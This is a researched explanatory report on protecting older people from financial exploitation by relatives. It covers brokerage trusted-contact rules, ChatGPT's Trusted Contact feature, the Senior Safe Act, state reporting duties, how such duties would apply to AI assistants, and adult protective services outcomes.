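Since February 2018, FINRA Rule 4512, *Customer Account Information*, has required American brokerage firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name and contact details of a trusted contact aged 18 or older for each account. The rule covers customers of all ages, except institutions and anyone with at least $50 million in assets. A customer can decline to name anyone and still open the account, though the firm must ask again when it periodically updates its records.

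The firm must tell the customer in writing what it may discuss with the contact. It may share account information to address possible financial exploitation. It may also ask the contact to confirm the customer's contact details, her health, and who holds her power of attorney or acts as her guardian, executor or trustee. Asking about the power of attorney is useful when a relative turns up with a new one, because the firm can find out whether the contact knows about it. The rule doesn't specify how much account information the firm may share, so one firm might mention an unusual withdrawal and another might read out the balance.

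FINRA stresses that the contact can't make decisions about the account or carry out transactions. If the sister thinks the son is stealing, she can talk to the widow or report it herself, but the firm won't freeze the account on her orders.

Rule 4512 lets the firm call the contact but doesn't require it to. The firm must notify the contact only if it places a hold under Rule 2165, and an email or a phone message is then enough, according to FINRA's guidance. A message on a shared family phone could reach the wrong person.

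### How many customers name someone

In a 2024 survey by FINRA's educational foundation, 42% of investors said they had named a trusted contact, up from 38% in 2021, and 53% said they had not. Of those without a contact, 81% (about 43% of all investors surveyed) did not recall being asked for one. Some may have forgotten a question on a form, and others may have accounts opened before 2018, for which a firm needs to ask only when it updates the customer's information.

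Almost half of those without a contact said they were willing to name one. If all of them did, the share with a contact would rise to about 68%. But these are people of all ages with investment accounts, so the figures may not apply to a frail woman whose son runs her current account. FINRA's figures also don't show whom customers named, or whether calling the contact ever stopped a theft.

Some customers name a contact for one account and overlook their others. In August 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let a customer's choice cover all her accounts at a firm. It also wants to let firms use the more familiar term "emergency contact".

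If a customer has named nobody, some firms' account agreements let the firm call a family member or someone "reasonably associated" with her, and some state laws have similar provisions. This is riskier because the firm chooses whom to call, and it may well choose the son suspected of exploiting her because his number is the one it has.

### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* announced a similar feature for adults who may be at risk of harming themselves. Parents of teenagers could already receive alerts of this kind. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, OpenAI introduced its protections for minors in September 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who took his own life sued the company.

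The user enters one other adult's name and email address in their ChatGPT account settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. They don't need their own account, according to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*.

If automated systems later flag a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact first. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation and usually aims to finish within an hour. If they find signs of a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message with the general reason, a request to check in with the user, and a link to advice on how to have the conversation. The message doesn't include chat details or a transcript.

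The feature doesn't cover financial exploitation. If a woman types that her son has emptied her savings, Trusted Contact won't alert anyone.

OpenAI's launch post referred to self-harm, but a later version of the company's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* refers to suicide. It isn't clear whether the company also changed what its systems look for. Notices can now arrive by WhatsApp as well. In September 2026, OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with ChatGPT's voice mode (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). That would be a serious gap in an assistant for older people, many of whom would rather talk than type.

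OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" of the feature but gave no numbers. The reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never received a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account didn't get one either, and when she asked about the feature, the chatbot suggested she was thinking of another app. The test was small and informal, but it points to the same problem as FINRA's survey, which is that people can't name a contact if they don't know the option exists. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that offering the feature to all users before an emergency would be ideal.

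### What would have to change for financial exploitation

Human review would help with financial exploitation too, because most flags could be false alarms, but it would probably help less than it does with suicide. A person's own words are direct evidence that she is thinking of killing herself. If she says that her son is stealing, she is making a claim about someone else, and the reviewers would have no bank statement to check it against.

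ChatGPT's warning to the user would also be dangerous if the person who set up the assistant could read the conversation. A son who sees "We may notify your sister" on his mother's screen knows that she has said something about him. The company could explain the feature to the mother at set-up, then phone her when she is alone to warn her of a particular notice.

The assistant could send the contact a general message, for example that the mother has talked about money in a way that raised concern, without accusing anyone. But the sister might then phone her brother to ask whether everything is all right, so the assistant should ask her in the message to speak to their mother first, in private.

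### Who can remove the contact

The user can remove the contact in the account settings, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. To replace the contact, the user removes them, enters the new person's details and waits for that person to accept. The contact can also leave by writing to OpenAI's support team.

OpenAI's instructions don't mention a relative who manages the account for someone else. A son who has his mother's password could presumably remove his sister as the contact, enter his own email address and accept the invitation. The sister would get a brief notice that she was no longer the contact, which might prompt her to ask why. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on her noticing the message and guessing that their mother didn't make the change.

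OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* says that a contact who asks to leave may have to wait up to a week. The company mentions no wait when someone removes the contact from the settings. So a son with access to his mother's account could replace his sister as the contact on the day their mother first asks where her money has gone.

### When the contact is the exploiter

An older person may name her exploiter as the person to notify because she trusts him. The woman in the Virginia study whose favourite nephew kept telling her "All is well" would quite likely have named him. The relative who sets up the assistant may also enter his own name, usually innocently, since he is the one most likely to answer the phone.

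Suppose a firm calls a son who is stealing from his mother and asks about her health. He says that she has early dementia, imagines thefts, and gave him power of attorney last year, all of which may be true. The firm now has a reassuring explanation, and he knows the firm suspects something. Notifying him was worse than notifying nobody, because he can now take the rest of the money from another account, tell his mother what to say, or cancel her assistant.

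The table compares four ways to reduce this risk.

| Remedy | If she chose the exploiter | If the configurer entered himself | Cost if she has only one relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| She makes the choice herself, while capable | Doesn't help | Helps | She may see no one else to name |
| A second contact from outside the household | Helps | Helps, if he can't pick or remove that person | She must tell a friend or professional about her money |
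| Changes take effect after a delay | Doesn't help | Helps only if she had already named someone else | He keeps getting notices after she stops trusting him |
| The suspected person is never notified | Helps, if it's clear whom she suspects | Helps, on the same condition | There may be nobody left to notify |

The company could ask the dependent user whom she wants it to call, while the configurer is out of the room. She doesn't need to be in perfect health to answer, since a woman who can't follow a mortgage contract may still know that she trusts her sister. Her choice can go out of date, so the company should ask again every year or so while she can still answer, and keep a record of her answers in case the configurer later claims that she changed her mind. If her son is her only relative, asking her privately does her little harm but may not protect her from him.

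Suppose a mother names her son and a neighbour as contacts, and someone is stealing from her. There is a 30% chance that the thief is the son and a 5% chance that it is the neighbour. If the company notifies only the son, there is a 70% chance that it reaches an honest person. If it notifies both, it is certain to reach an honest person, as long as only one person is stealing, but the chance that it also alerts the thief rises from 30% to 35%. A second contact therefore works best if the company can leave out the one it suspects. ChatGPT lets users name only one contact.

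An outsider isn't automatically safe, since friends and paid carers steal from older people too. A woman with one relative might choose an old colleague, a neighbour or her lawyer, but the lawyer may charge for the work, and she may not want the neighbour to know how much she has in the bank. The second contact should be optional, so that people with nobody to ask can still use the assistant.

If a son who set up his mother's assistant tries to replace the contact, the company could delay the change by two weeks and immediately tell both his mother and the existing contact. This would stop him from quietly removing his sister just before he sells the house, but it wouldn't help if he had named himself as the contact on the first day.

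A delay can also protect an exploitative relative. If the mother finds out that her son is stealing and asks the company to stop notifying him, it should do so at once. The company should apply the delay only to changes the configurer makes, and only while the existing contact can be reached. Otherwise, a woman whose only contact has died would have to wait two weeks before a friend could take over.

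An assistant could leave out a suspected contact, as brokerage firms can under Rule 2165, but it would have to work out who the older person means. A mother may complain about "my boy" when the contact is listed as Mark, and she may have two sons. The assistant should also be wary of notifying Mark's wife, who may live on the same money. When it's unclear who is involved, a person at the company should decide before any notice goes out.

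This is probably the most important of the four remedies, because it prevents the notice that does the most harm. It's also the hardest on a woman with only one relative. If her memory is failing and she wrongly accuses an honest son, the company won't ask him about the money, even though he's the only person who could show that it went to an aide. To limit the damage, the company should withhold only notices about the suspected theft, since he still needs to know if she falls.

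The remedies work better together. During set-up, the mother could privately name two people, at least one from outside the household, and the person who configures the assistant could change the list only after a delay. The company would then notify whichever contact was not under suspicion.

If the older person has only one relative and no friend she wants to involve, the assistant will have nobody to notify once that relative comes under suspicion. The assistant can still help her ask the bank for a statement, or give her the number for adult protective services and let her decide whether to call.

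## When bank staff may report and when they must

When an older woman has nobody left to notify, her bank manager may still have seen the money leaving her account. The manager can call adult protective services or the police even if the customer never does. Federal law protects some bank staff who make such a report but doesn't require them to make it, though about half the states do.

### Why Congress passed the Senior Safe Act

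A bank that reports a son for stealing from his mother reveals details of her account and accuses him of a crime. If the bank is wrong, the mother might sue it for breaching her privacy and the son for defamation. Fear of such lawsuits could discourage banks from reporting, according to AARP (2018).

Reporting carried less privacy risk than many banks thought. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law, limits what financial firms may reveal about their customers. In 2013, eight federal agencies said that reporting the financial abuse of older adults to the authorities generally doesn't violate it. Their guidance covered only that law, so it would not have helped a bank defend against a defamation claim. In 2019, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that privacy concerns still left many institutions unsure whether to report.

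In 2014, Maine's regulators, banks, credit unions and agencies for older people started a training programme called Senior$afe. It taught managers and frontline staff, such as tellers, to recognise exploitation and know where to report it, according to Investment Executive. InvestmentNews' *Senator says advisers need more protection in reporting elder financial abuse* reported that after a year, 210 employees had completed the training and adult protective services had received 20 referrals. Senator Susan Collins of Maine quoted testimony in which the head of one of the programme's partner organisations called it "an extraordinary success". The figures don't show how many referrals were correct, or how many the same staff would have made without training.

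Judith Shaw, Maine's securities administrator, described the programme to a Senate committee in 2015. Collins and Senator Claire McCaskill then wrote a bill based on it and added protection from lawsuits, which Collins called a key feature. In a Senate speech transcribed by Vote Smart, she objected to an amendment by Senator Elizabeth Warren that would have limited this protection to claims under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. With that limit, the son could still have sued for defamation. The Senior Safe Act, which became law on 24 May 2018, has no such limit.

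### What the Act protects

The Act is section 303 of a larger banking law, U.S. Congress' *S. 2155*, and appears in the US Code at 12 U.S.C. 3423. It gives people immunity from being sued or penalised for telling an authority about suspected exploitation. The table shows the conditions for immunity, with an example of what falls outside each.

| Condition | What the Act covers | What it doesn't cover |
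|---|---|---|
| Customer | Anyone aged 65 or over | A 62-year-old with dementia |
| Institution | Banks, credit unions, investment advisers, broker-dealers, insurance companies and agencies, and transfer agents | A care home |
| Person reporting | Supervisors, compliance staff and legal staff, and the licensed people who sell investments or insurance | A bank teller |
| Training | Someone who had the required training before reporting | Someone who took the course afterwards |
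| Recipient | Adult protective services, law enforcement and financial regulators | The customer's sister |
| Manner | A report made in good faith and with reasonable care | A report made out of spite |

The Act's definition of exploitation fits theft by relatives well because it includes improper acts by "a caregiver or a fiduciary" who uses an older person's resources for personal gain. A son who holds his mother's power of attorney can therefore be an exploiter even though he was entitled to sign her cheques.

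The Act's immunity doesn't cover tellers, which is odd because Maine's programme trained them and they are often the ones who see an older customer and a relative together. Under the Act, a teller is supposed to tell a supervisor, who can then make a protected report. If the teller phones adult protective services herself, neither she nor the bank has immunity under the Act, though state law may protect them.

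The training must teach staff the common signs of exploitation and how to report it, both within the firm and to the authorities. It must also cover customers' privacy and suit each person's job. New staff have up to a year to complete the training, and the firm must keep records of who has completed it.

The Act doesn't define good faith or reasonable care. Presumably, good faith requires honesty and reasonable care requires some checking. Suppose a customer's daughter tells a compliance officer that her brother is stealing from their mother, and the officer reports him without opening the mother's account records. The officer may honestly believe the accusation but still have failed to take reasonable care. If the brother sues, a court may have to decide whether the officer took reasonable care, so even a careful reporter could end up in court.

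The bank's immunity has separate conditions. Someone in one of the eligible roles must have made the report while working for the bank. Before the report, the bank must also have trained everyone in those roles, as well as anyone who may regularly deal with older customers or who may review their records or transactions. Suppose a bank has 200 such employees, and one of them, a teller who has worked there for two years, never took the training. Under a literal reading, the compliance officer who reports the son is still immune, but the bank is not.

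It is unclear whether a teller hired last month would cause the same problem. The Act gives her a year to take the course, but the condition for the bank's immunity makes no exception for new staff. *Compliance Spotlight*, a summary of the Act in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, mentions only the training of the person who reports. A cautious bank should follow the statute and train new tellers before they serve customers.

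The immunity covers only the disclosure. It doesn't protect a bank from liability for delaying a payment, calling a trusted contact or making a payment it should have questioned. It also doesn't stop a bank from dismissing an employee for reporting a valuable customer's son.

The Act doesn't require anyone to report or any institution to offer the training, but an institution that doesn't offer it won't have immunity. Nine states required financial institutions to train staff when the Wyoming Legislature (2022) compared state laws.

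A different federal law requires banks to report some suspicious transactions to FinCEN. According to the California Assembly Committee on Banking and Finance's *Mandated reporters of suspected financial abuse of an elder or dependent adult* (2026), this duty covers transactions of $5,000 or more. It can apply when a payment has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer and the bank can't find a reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 days from first detecting the activity to file a report, and must not tell anyone involved that it has filed.

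A filing with FinCEN may do little for the mother, because FinCEN doesn't send anyone to see her. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau studied elder exploitation filings made from 2013 to 2017 and found that only 28% mentioned a direct report to adult protective services, law enforcement or another authority. Some banks may have made such a report without mentioning it, but the figure suggests that many cases never reached anyone who could visit the customer.

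### How many states make reporting a duty

Twenty-six states and the District of Columbia require at least some bank staff, or the bank itself, to report suspected exploitation to a state or local authority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counted these in April 2019, and newer evidence supports the count.

Kohn, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mandated Reporting of Elder Abuse*, found that 16 states require nearly everyone to report elder abuse and another 20 require reports from financial institutions or financial workers. But eight of those 20 states' laws cover only the securities industry, and Illinois's covers accountants but not bank staff. Missouri is among the 16, but its general duty concerns serious physical harm and bullying. Excluding these ten states leaves 26 that require bank staff to report financial exploitation. Some other states, such as Washington, require a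 report only if the bank holds a payment.

States differ on who must report. The duty covers all bank personnel in Colorado, officers but not tellers in Kansas, and bank managers in the District of Columbia. In Rhode Island, an employee who suspects exploitation tells the bank, which must assess the suspicion and report to the state, according to the statute published by Counsel Stack. South Carolina's general duty requires actual knowledge of exploitation, while reasonable suspicion is enough in most states with such laws.

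### How California's duty works

California makes every officer and employee of a bank or credit union a mandated reporter, someone legally required to report suspected abuse. GovBuddy's *AB 871* (2026) reproduces the current statute and a version that takes effect in 2028.

Suppose an 82-year-old woman comes to a bank counter in Sacramento on a Monday with her son, who holds her power of attorney. He asks the teller to move $9,000 of her savings to his own account to pay for her new roof. His mother looks puzzled and says she rents her flat.

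The teller has dealt with the mother directly, and what she heard concerns a transaction she is handling. She must report if someone with similar training would reasonably believe, on the same facts, that the mother is a victim of financial abuse. A false story about a $9,000 transfer to the son probably meets that standard, and the teller doesn't have to prove anything. A colleague who sees only the paperwork can also have a duty to report, based on that information alone.

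The teller must report by telephone or through a confidential website immediately or as soon as she practically can. If she phones on Monday, a written or online report must reach adult protective services or local police by Wednesday. She and her manager can agree that he will report for both of them, but if she learns that he hasn't, she must do it herself.

The teller doesn't have to report the mother's claim that her son steals from her if the teller knows of no other evidence and reasonably believes, using her professional judgement, that no abuse took place. A teller who isn't sure can't rely on this exception. The statute doesn't require her to investigate.

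A bank whose employee fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000, or $5,000 if the failure was wilful, however much was stolen. The bank pays the penalty, not the employee. Only the state attorney general, a district attorney or a county's lawyer can sue for it, so the mother can't. She would also find it hard to use the missed report in an ordinary negligence claim. Kohn and colleagues note that a California court refused to treat the reporting duty as a standard of care in a case against Bank of America, and that a Rhode Island court reached a similar result.

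From January 2028, California banks will also have to report each case to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center within two working days. The rule is meant for online scams, because the FBI can sometimes stop a wire transfer if it hears quickly. But the wording makes no exception for offline cases, so banks will apparently have to report a son who withdraws cash at the counter too.

Within 48 hours of the FBI report, the bank must tell the older person that it has filed one, using the contact method she prefers. This could be dangerous if a relative is the suspect. For example, if the bank emails her at an address her son set up and reads, he will learn about the report. The statute makes no exception for such cases, though breaking the notice rule carries no penalty. The California Bankers Association raised a different objection, that early notices would needlessly alarm customers whose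 transactions turned out to be legitimate, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Mandated reporters of suspected financial abuse of an elder or dependent adult* (2026).

### Whether a duty works better than a permission

The Senior Safe Act makes it safer for banks to report suspected exploitation but doesn't require them to. A branch manager may stay silent to avoid losing a customer, angering her family or filling in forms. A legal duty to report gives him a reason to act anyway, and he can tell the family that he had no choice. McGuire (2019) recommends a federal reporting duty for banks, partly in the hope that states would then pass stricter laws.

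A duty to report has the drawback of penalising only failures to report. A manager who reports an innocent son in good faith usually has legal protection, but the bank may be fined if a manager ignores a real theft. The bank's safest policy is therefore defensive reporting, which means reporting every doubtful case whether or not this helps the customer.

Suppose a bank has 100 suspicious cases and relatives are stealing in 14 of them. If staff must report their suspicions, they report all 100. If they may report but don't have to, they report only the 30 that worry them most, which include eight of the thefts. Mandatory reporting therefore brings six more thefts to the authorities' attention, along with 64 more honest families. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the authorities can do for the six and how much an investigation harms the 64.

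These numbers are invented, and real evidence is scarce. Kohn and colleagues found five studies of whether reporting duties increase reports of elder abuse. Two found an increase and three found no significant effect. The only study specifically about financial exploitation covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and found no significant increase in reporting when states adopted such duties.

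One of the studies that found an increase compared six-month periods before and after Washington State's law took effect in July 1985. Reports almost doubled, and cases that were unsuitable or in which the agency lost contact with the person rose by 56%. The share of reports that investigators confirmed hardly changed, so the number of confirmed cases would have almost doubled too, though Kohn and colleagues treat the unchanged share as a weakness of the law. The study covered every kind of elder abuse, and the rise may have faded after the first few months.

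People don't always report abuse, even when the law requires it. In a study of Alabama emergency departments, licensed practical nurses said they had seen more mistreatment than doctors or registered nurses had. The practical nurses were mandated reporters, but none of them had reported a case to the authorities. Prosecutors seldom enforce such duties. Kohn and colleagues cite a study that found four charges for failing to report abuse of dependent adults in Iowa over about ten years. Courts dismissed three, and the fourth led to a fine.

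There is even less evidence of defensive reporting by banks. The California Bankers Association warned that sending reports to more agencies would produce many that were unlikely to achieve anything, but its members would have to do the extra work. Banks' filings to FinCEN about elder exploitation quadrupled between 2013 and 2017, possibly because banks were protecting themselves, staff were getting better at spotting exploitation, or there was more of it.

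Some evidence suggests that rules can work even when they permit action without requiring it. Kohn and colleagues describe a study that found a fall of about 5% in fraud and personal bankruptcies under rules that let brokers temporarily freeze suspicious transactions. But letting staff report a suspicious payment may do less good than letting them stop it.

Training may matter more than whether the law permits or requires a report. Maine got its referrals by training staff, before the Senior Safe Act existed. In the other study that found an increase, the researchers suggested that public education and professional training might explain part of it. Kohn and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't justify recommending that states require reporting. They suggest that states that already require it consider making it optional when the victim has full mental capacity or is not at risk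 of serious further harm. That seems sensible for banks too, although a teller can't always judge whether a customer has capacity.

### Applying the Senior Safe Act to an AI assistant

Suppose a mother tells an AI assistant that her son has emptied her savings account, and someone reports this to adult protective services. Whether the Act gives immunity depends on who reports it and whom they work for. The answers here are based on the Act's wording, which a court or regulator could interpret differently.

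An AI company is not on the Act's list of institutions, even if it sells an assistant that discusses money or that a family has linked to a bank account. A company that is legally an investment adviser is on the list, so an automated investment service could qualify. An ordinary AI company's staff would have no immunity under the Act, however carefully they checked the mother's story before reporting.

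An AI model also can't be the person who reports. The Act protects an "individual" who has worked in a supervisory, compliance or legal role, or as a licensed representative, and has taken the required training. "Individual" here plainly means a human being. Institutions provide the training to their officers, employees and representatives, so training a model on thousands of descriptions of elder exploitation doesn't meet the requirement.

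A bank that runs its own AI assistant is on the Act's list, but its immunity depends on a human reporter. The mother might type her complaint into the bank's chatbot, which flags the conversation to a compliance officer. The officer checks the account, finds three large transfers to the son, and calls adult protective services. The officer has immunity if she has had the training. The bank has it too if it has trained all the staff the Act requires it to train, and the chatbot doesn't count as an untrained employee.

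If the chatbot instead emails adult protective services automatically, no eligible individual has made the disclosure, and the bank probably has no immunity under the Act. Adding the officer's name to an email she never read might not fix this. Even if a court accepted that she had made the report, she would struggle to show reasonable care, particularly if most of the chatbot's flags were false alarms.

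The table shows how the Act would probably apply, assuming each report is honest and everyone at the bank who needs the training has had it.

| Who reports to adult protective services | Immunity for the person | Immunity for the company |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's compliance officer, after checking a chatbot's flag | Yes | Yes |
| A bank teller who has read the chat | No | No |
| A bank's chatbot, automatically | Nobody to protect | Probably not |
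| An employee of an AI company | No | No |
| An AI company's assistant, automatically | Nobody to protect | No |

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers outside contractors. Suppose a bank pays another firm to review its chatbot's flags, and one of that firm's reviewers makes the report. The Act protects someone who served in a compliance function "for" a bank, which could include the reviewer if she has had the training. But the bank is immune only if it employed her, so she might have immunity when the bank does not.

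An AI company could pass its concern to the mother's bank and let a compliance officer there decide whether to report. The officer's report could have immunity, but the company's message to the bank would not, because a bank is not one of the authorities the Act lists. The Act also does not protect the company for refusing the son's instructions or warning the mother about him, since neither is a disclosure to an authority.

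State law may fill some of these gaps. In a state such as Texas, where nearly everyone has a duty to report, an AI company's employee who reads the mother's conversation may have the same duty as her neighbour. Kohn and colleagues write that people who report in good faith generally have some immunity even where they have no duty to report. New York protects "any person" from civil liability for a good-faith report to social services or the police about an adult who may be in danger. New York law could protect an employee who called them about the mother, even though the Senior Safe Act doesn't.

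## What happens after a report, and when the older person does not want one

After someone makes a report to adult protective services, a caseworker visits the older person, usually within days. The caseworker decides whether the evidence supports the allegation and offers help, which the older person can normally turn down. A report doesn't freeze a bank account or start a prosecution.

### From the phone call to the finding

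Suppose a neighbour phones the state hotline because a grandson is using an 81-year-old woman's bank card. The hotline worker first checks whether the woman is eligible for the agency's services. Age alone may be enough in only 16 of the 56 state and territorial programmes, according to the Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023*, the annual federal count. Most of the others also require a disability or another vulnerability, so they might turn away a report about a healthy 81-year-old.

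If the agency accepts the report, a caseworker interviews the older person, looks at her health, finances and home, and may talk to relatives and others who know the situation. Agencies start 61% of investigations within a day and 95% within a week. Under a 2024 rule in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, a caseworker should visit within 24 hours if there is an immediate risk of death, irreparable harm or a significant loss of money. States have until May 2028 to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Adult Protective Services* (2026).

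The agency then "substantiates" the allegation if the evidence supports it under state law. In two thirds of programmes, the test is whether the allegation is more likely true than not. The median investigation takes 36 days, while in Florida and Minnesota a bank's first hold on a payment lasts three weeks. Unless the hold is extended, the money may leave the account before the agency reaches a finding.

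The table shows the newest national figures, for the year to September 2023.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,531,766 | |
| Reports accepted for investigation | 885,267 | 57.8% of reports |
| People whose cases agencies investigated | 876,236 | |
| People with a substantiated allegation ("victims") | 303,338 | 34.6% of people investigated |
| Victims of financial exploitation | 47,503 | 15.7% of victims |

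These figures include younger adults with disabilities, though 82% of victims were 60 or over. About 65% of victims were neglecting themselves, for example by not eating or washing, and many of those cases involved no perpetrator. Another 10,813 people were victims of exploitation that their states did not classify as either financial or non-financial. California had just over half of the 47,503 victims of financial exploitation, so the national share depends heavily on how one state handles its cases.

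Financial exploitation is hard to substantiate. In the 36 states that provide details (California is not among them), agencies substantiated 15.2% of these allegations, found 59.1% unsupported, and could not decide about 15.1%. They substantiated 45.7% of self-neglect allegations.

A report can be accurate and still go unsupported, so the 85% of financial reports that were unsupported can't all be counted as false alarms. State officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that victims are reluctant to implicate relatives and other caregivers (*HHS Could Do More to Encourage State Reporting*). If the grandmother insists that she gave her grandson the money, the caseworker may have no other evidence. Some of the unsupported reports must also have concerned honest families, but the national data can't show how many.

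### What the agency offers and what she can refuse

Agencies completed protective services in 26% of exploitation cases, compared with 47% of self-neglect cases. They closed more than half of the exploitation cases once the investigation ended. One reason may be that it is easier for an agency to arrange meals for someone who isn't eating than to stop a grandson from stealing.

The agency also can't arrest him. New Mexico Adult Protective Services' *2025 APS Annual Report* (2026) explains that caseworkers there have no power to conduct criminal investigations or file charges, so they refer evidence of a crime to the police. Nationally, agencies worked with police or prosecutors in at least 11% of victims' cases. The true share could be much higher, because records for more than half the cases don't show whether another agency was involved.

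An adult with capacity may refuse help. NAPSA's *Recommended Minimum Program Standards* (2014) also recognise her right to make decisions that depart from social norms, as long as they don't harm others. States differ on whether she can refuse the investigation too. Oregon's *OAR 411-020-0040* lets her decline to take part. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations requires the agency to make reasonable efforts to continue the investigation without her, and then to offer services, which she may refuse if she has capacity.

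If the agency believes she can't make the decision herself, it can ask a court to authorise services against her will or to appoint a guardian to make some or all of her decisions.

Refusals ended about 8% of the cases in which agencies had substantiated exploitation. People probably refuse more often than that, because an agency is less likely to substantiate a case if the victim won't talk.

### Whether victims recover their money and end up safer

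Few victims seem to get their money back. AARP calls restitution "nearly impossible", and most of the victims in the Virginia study recovered nothing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that victims may have a better chance when the thief used a debit or credit card, partly because they or their caregivers are more likely to notice the loss. It also finds that friends and relatives help by checking statements, reporting the theft and handling the paperwork. A victim whose only relative is the thief doesn't get this help.

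Stopping a payment is more promising. DeLiema (2025), in *Financial Autonomy Versus Financial Safety*, examined Minnesota cases referred for a temporary hold. In 2024 the state opened 638 such investigations, and holds followed in 19% of them. Those holds protected $8 million, an average of about $66,000 per investigation with a hold, though the total doesn't show how much of the money relatives were trying to take.

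The evidence on safety is weaker. *Examining Adult Protective Services Outcomes* (Liu, Hass and colleagues, 2022) followed 556 cases in San Francisco and Napa. Caseworkers scored the abuse during the investigation and again when they closed the case. Financial abuse scores fell by 31%, the smallest fall of the four kinds of abuse studied, while neglect scores fell by 72%.

The study had no comparison group, and the caseworkers who arranged the help also did the scoring. High scores also tend to fall on a second measurement by chance, so the agencies' real effect may have been smaller. Clients who received financial planning services improved more than others, but only about 8% of those with financial abuse received them.

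In *Predicting Client Return to Adult Protective Services*, Gaeta, Gassoumis and Lovegrove (2023) found that about one in five of 946,477 clients in 19 states returned after their case had closed. They point out that a return isn't always a bad outcome. The abuse may have continued, or the client may have trusted the agency enough to accept help again.

Longer support may help. In Maine, the RISE programme provides advocates who keep working with the older person after the investigation, and sometimes with the person accused of harming them. *Replicating the RISE-APS elder abuse and self-neglect intervention model in new contexts* (Marnfeldt, Cox and colleagues, 2026) cites a 55% reduction in repeat investigations.

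That figure comes from *Effect of RISE on Repeat Elder Abuse and Self-Neglect Investigations* (Lewis, MacNeil and colleagues, 2023), which compared 154 RISE cases with 1,793 that received the usual service. The cases weren't randomly assigned, and those in RISE had far more complicated histories, so the result relies on a statistical correction. Lewis and colleagues estimated that the effect would be about half as large across all clients. The study also included self-neglect and every kind of abuse, so it can't show how well RISE works against theft by relatives.

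Other help addresses the effects of the theft. Hall and Lichtenberg (2025) found in *Successful Aging Thru Financial Empowerment (SAFE)* that 115 older clients of a financial coaching programme felt significantly less stress after six months.

### How a correct report can do harm

An accurate report of theft can still leave the older person worse off. A grandson who takes $300 a month from his grandmother may also cook, shop and drive her to the clinic. If he does this for ten hours a week, replacing him with an aide at $30 an hour would cost about $1,300 a month. If she can't afford that and no public programme covers it, she may lose the help that lets her live at home.

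In the 18 states with data, the share of victims living in a nursing home or other residential care rose from 10% at the start of the investigation to 17% at the end. The Administration for Community Living warns against blaming the investigation for every move into care, since a victim's health may have declined or the abuse may have made home unsafe. Most victims in the national data were neglecting themselves, and their living arrangements were often unknown.

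Guardianship can harm an older person more than the theft did. Depending on the court's order, she may lose the right to manage her money or choose where she lives. Liu and colleagues cite a study of agency clients in two New Jersey counties in which 36% ended up under guardianship and 36% in an institution. Those clients had all been referred for a geriatric assessment, so they were probably much frailer than most. According to a summary by the Administration for Community Living, the 2024 federal rule strengthens protections for clients at risk of guardianship and allows emergency action only as a last resort to protect life and safety.

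The grandson may also retaliate by shouting at her, stopping his visits, or pressing her to tell the caseworker that it was all a misunderstanding. The federal data don't include retaliation, so we can't tell from them how common it is. In *Responding to Older Adult Maltreatment*, however, 31 of 37 workers in geriatric care named fear of the consequences as a barrier to reporting. One had clients who feared losing their housing because the abuser worked there.

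### Why victims protect relatives

Most victims never go to the authorities. *Facilitators and Barriers for Elder Abuse Victims Seeking Help* (Burnes, Acierno and Hernandez-Tejada, 2019) found that 15.4% of a national sample of 304 victims had reported the abuse to the police or another authority. The sample covered emotional, physical and sexual abuse, so the rate for theft may differ.

Victims often worry about the relative as well as themselves. MacNeil, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Help-Seeking for Elder Abuse*, interviewed 32 victims in New York and Los Angeles. The victims described shame, guilt, fear of retaliation, fear of what might happen to the abuser, and a wish to keep the family together. Some sought help only when they reached a "tipping point".

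Parents may also see the abuse as their own failure. Hsieh and Mirza (2023), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, interviewed 12 pairs of older parents and adult children who cared for them. Parents abused by their children felt they had failed at raising them, and kept quiet to protect the family. Victims also worry about protecting the family outside cultures that expect parents to sacrifice themselves. *Managing abusive experiences*, based on interviews in Sweden, found that victims needed to be sure that help wouldn't hurt their family, often including the abuser.

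Many victims would accept help if the relative got help too. *Using RISE in Cases Diverting Defendants in Elder Abuse Scenarios* (Connolly, Ulrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that clients of adult protective services often wanted treatment, such as addiction treatment, for the person harming them. Some had hesitated to seek help because they feared losing their caregiver or being forced into a care home. A grandmother who refuses to have her grandson arrested might accept a place for him at a drug clinic.

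Families occasionally solve the problem themselves. In *Successful Informal Help-Seeking and Resolution of Elder Family Financial Exploitation*, Kilaberia and Stum (2020) describe a family that ended exploitation by a relative with help from other relatives and the community, while respecting the victim's wishes. Kilaberia and Stum chose the case because it stood out from the attempts of 23 families in a larger study, so most families probably can't count on the same result.

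If victims rarely report, training the relatives who care for them might help. *Prevention of Financial Abuse Among Elders Affected by Cognitive Decline* (Sun, 2024) describes a randomised trial in rural Michigan that the US Department of Justice funded. The researchers recruited 72 people caring for a relative with dementia. The training group received caseworker support and lessons on exploitation, with up to six home visits planned.

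Among the 55 caregivers analysed, those in the training group became more competent than the control group at working with adult protective services after three and six months. Differences that large would arise by chance in roughly one trial in ten even if the training did nothing, and the gap had mostly closed by nine months. Both groups got better at recognising exploitation and finding local help, with no significant difference between them.

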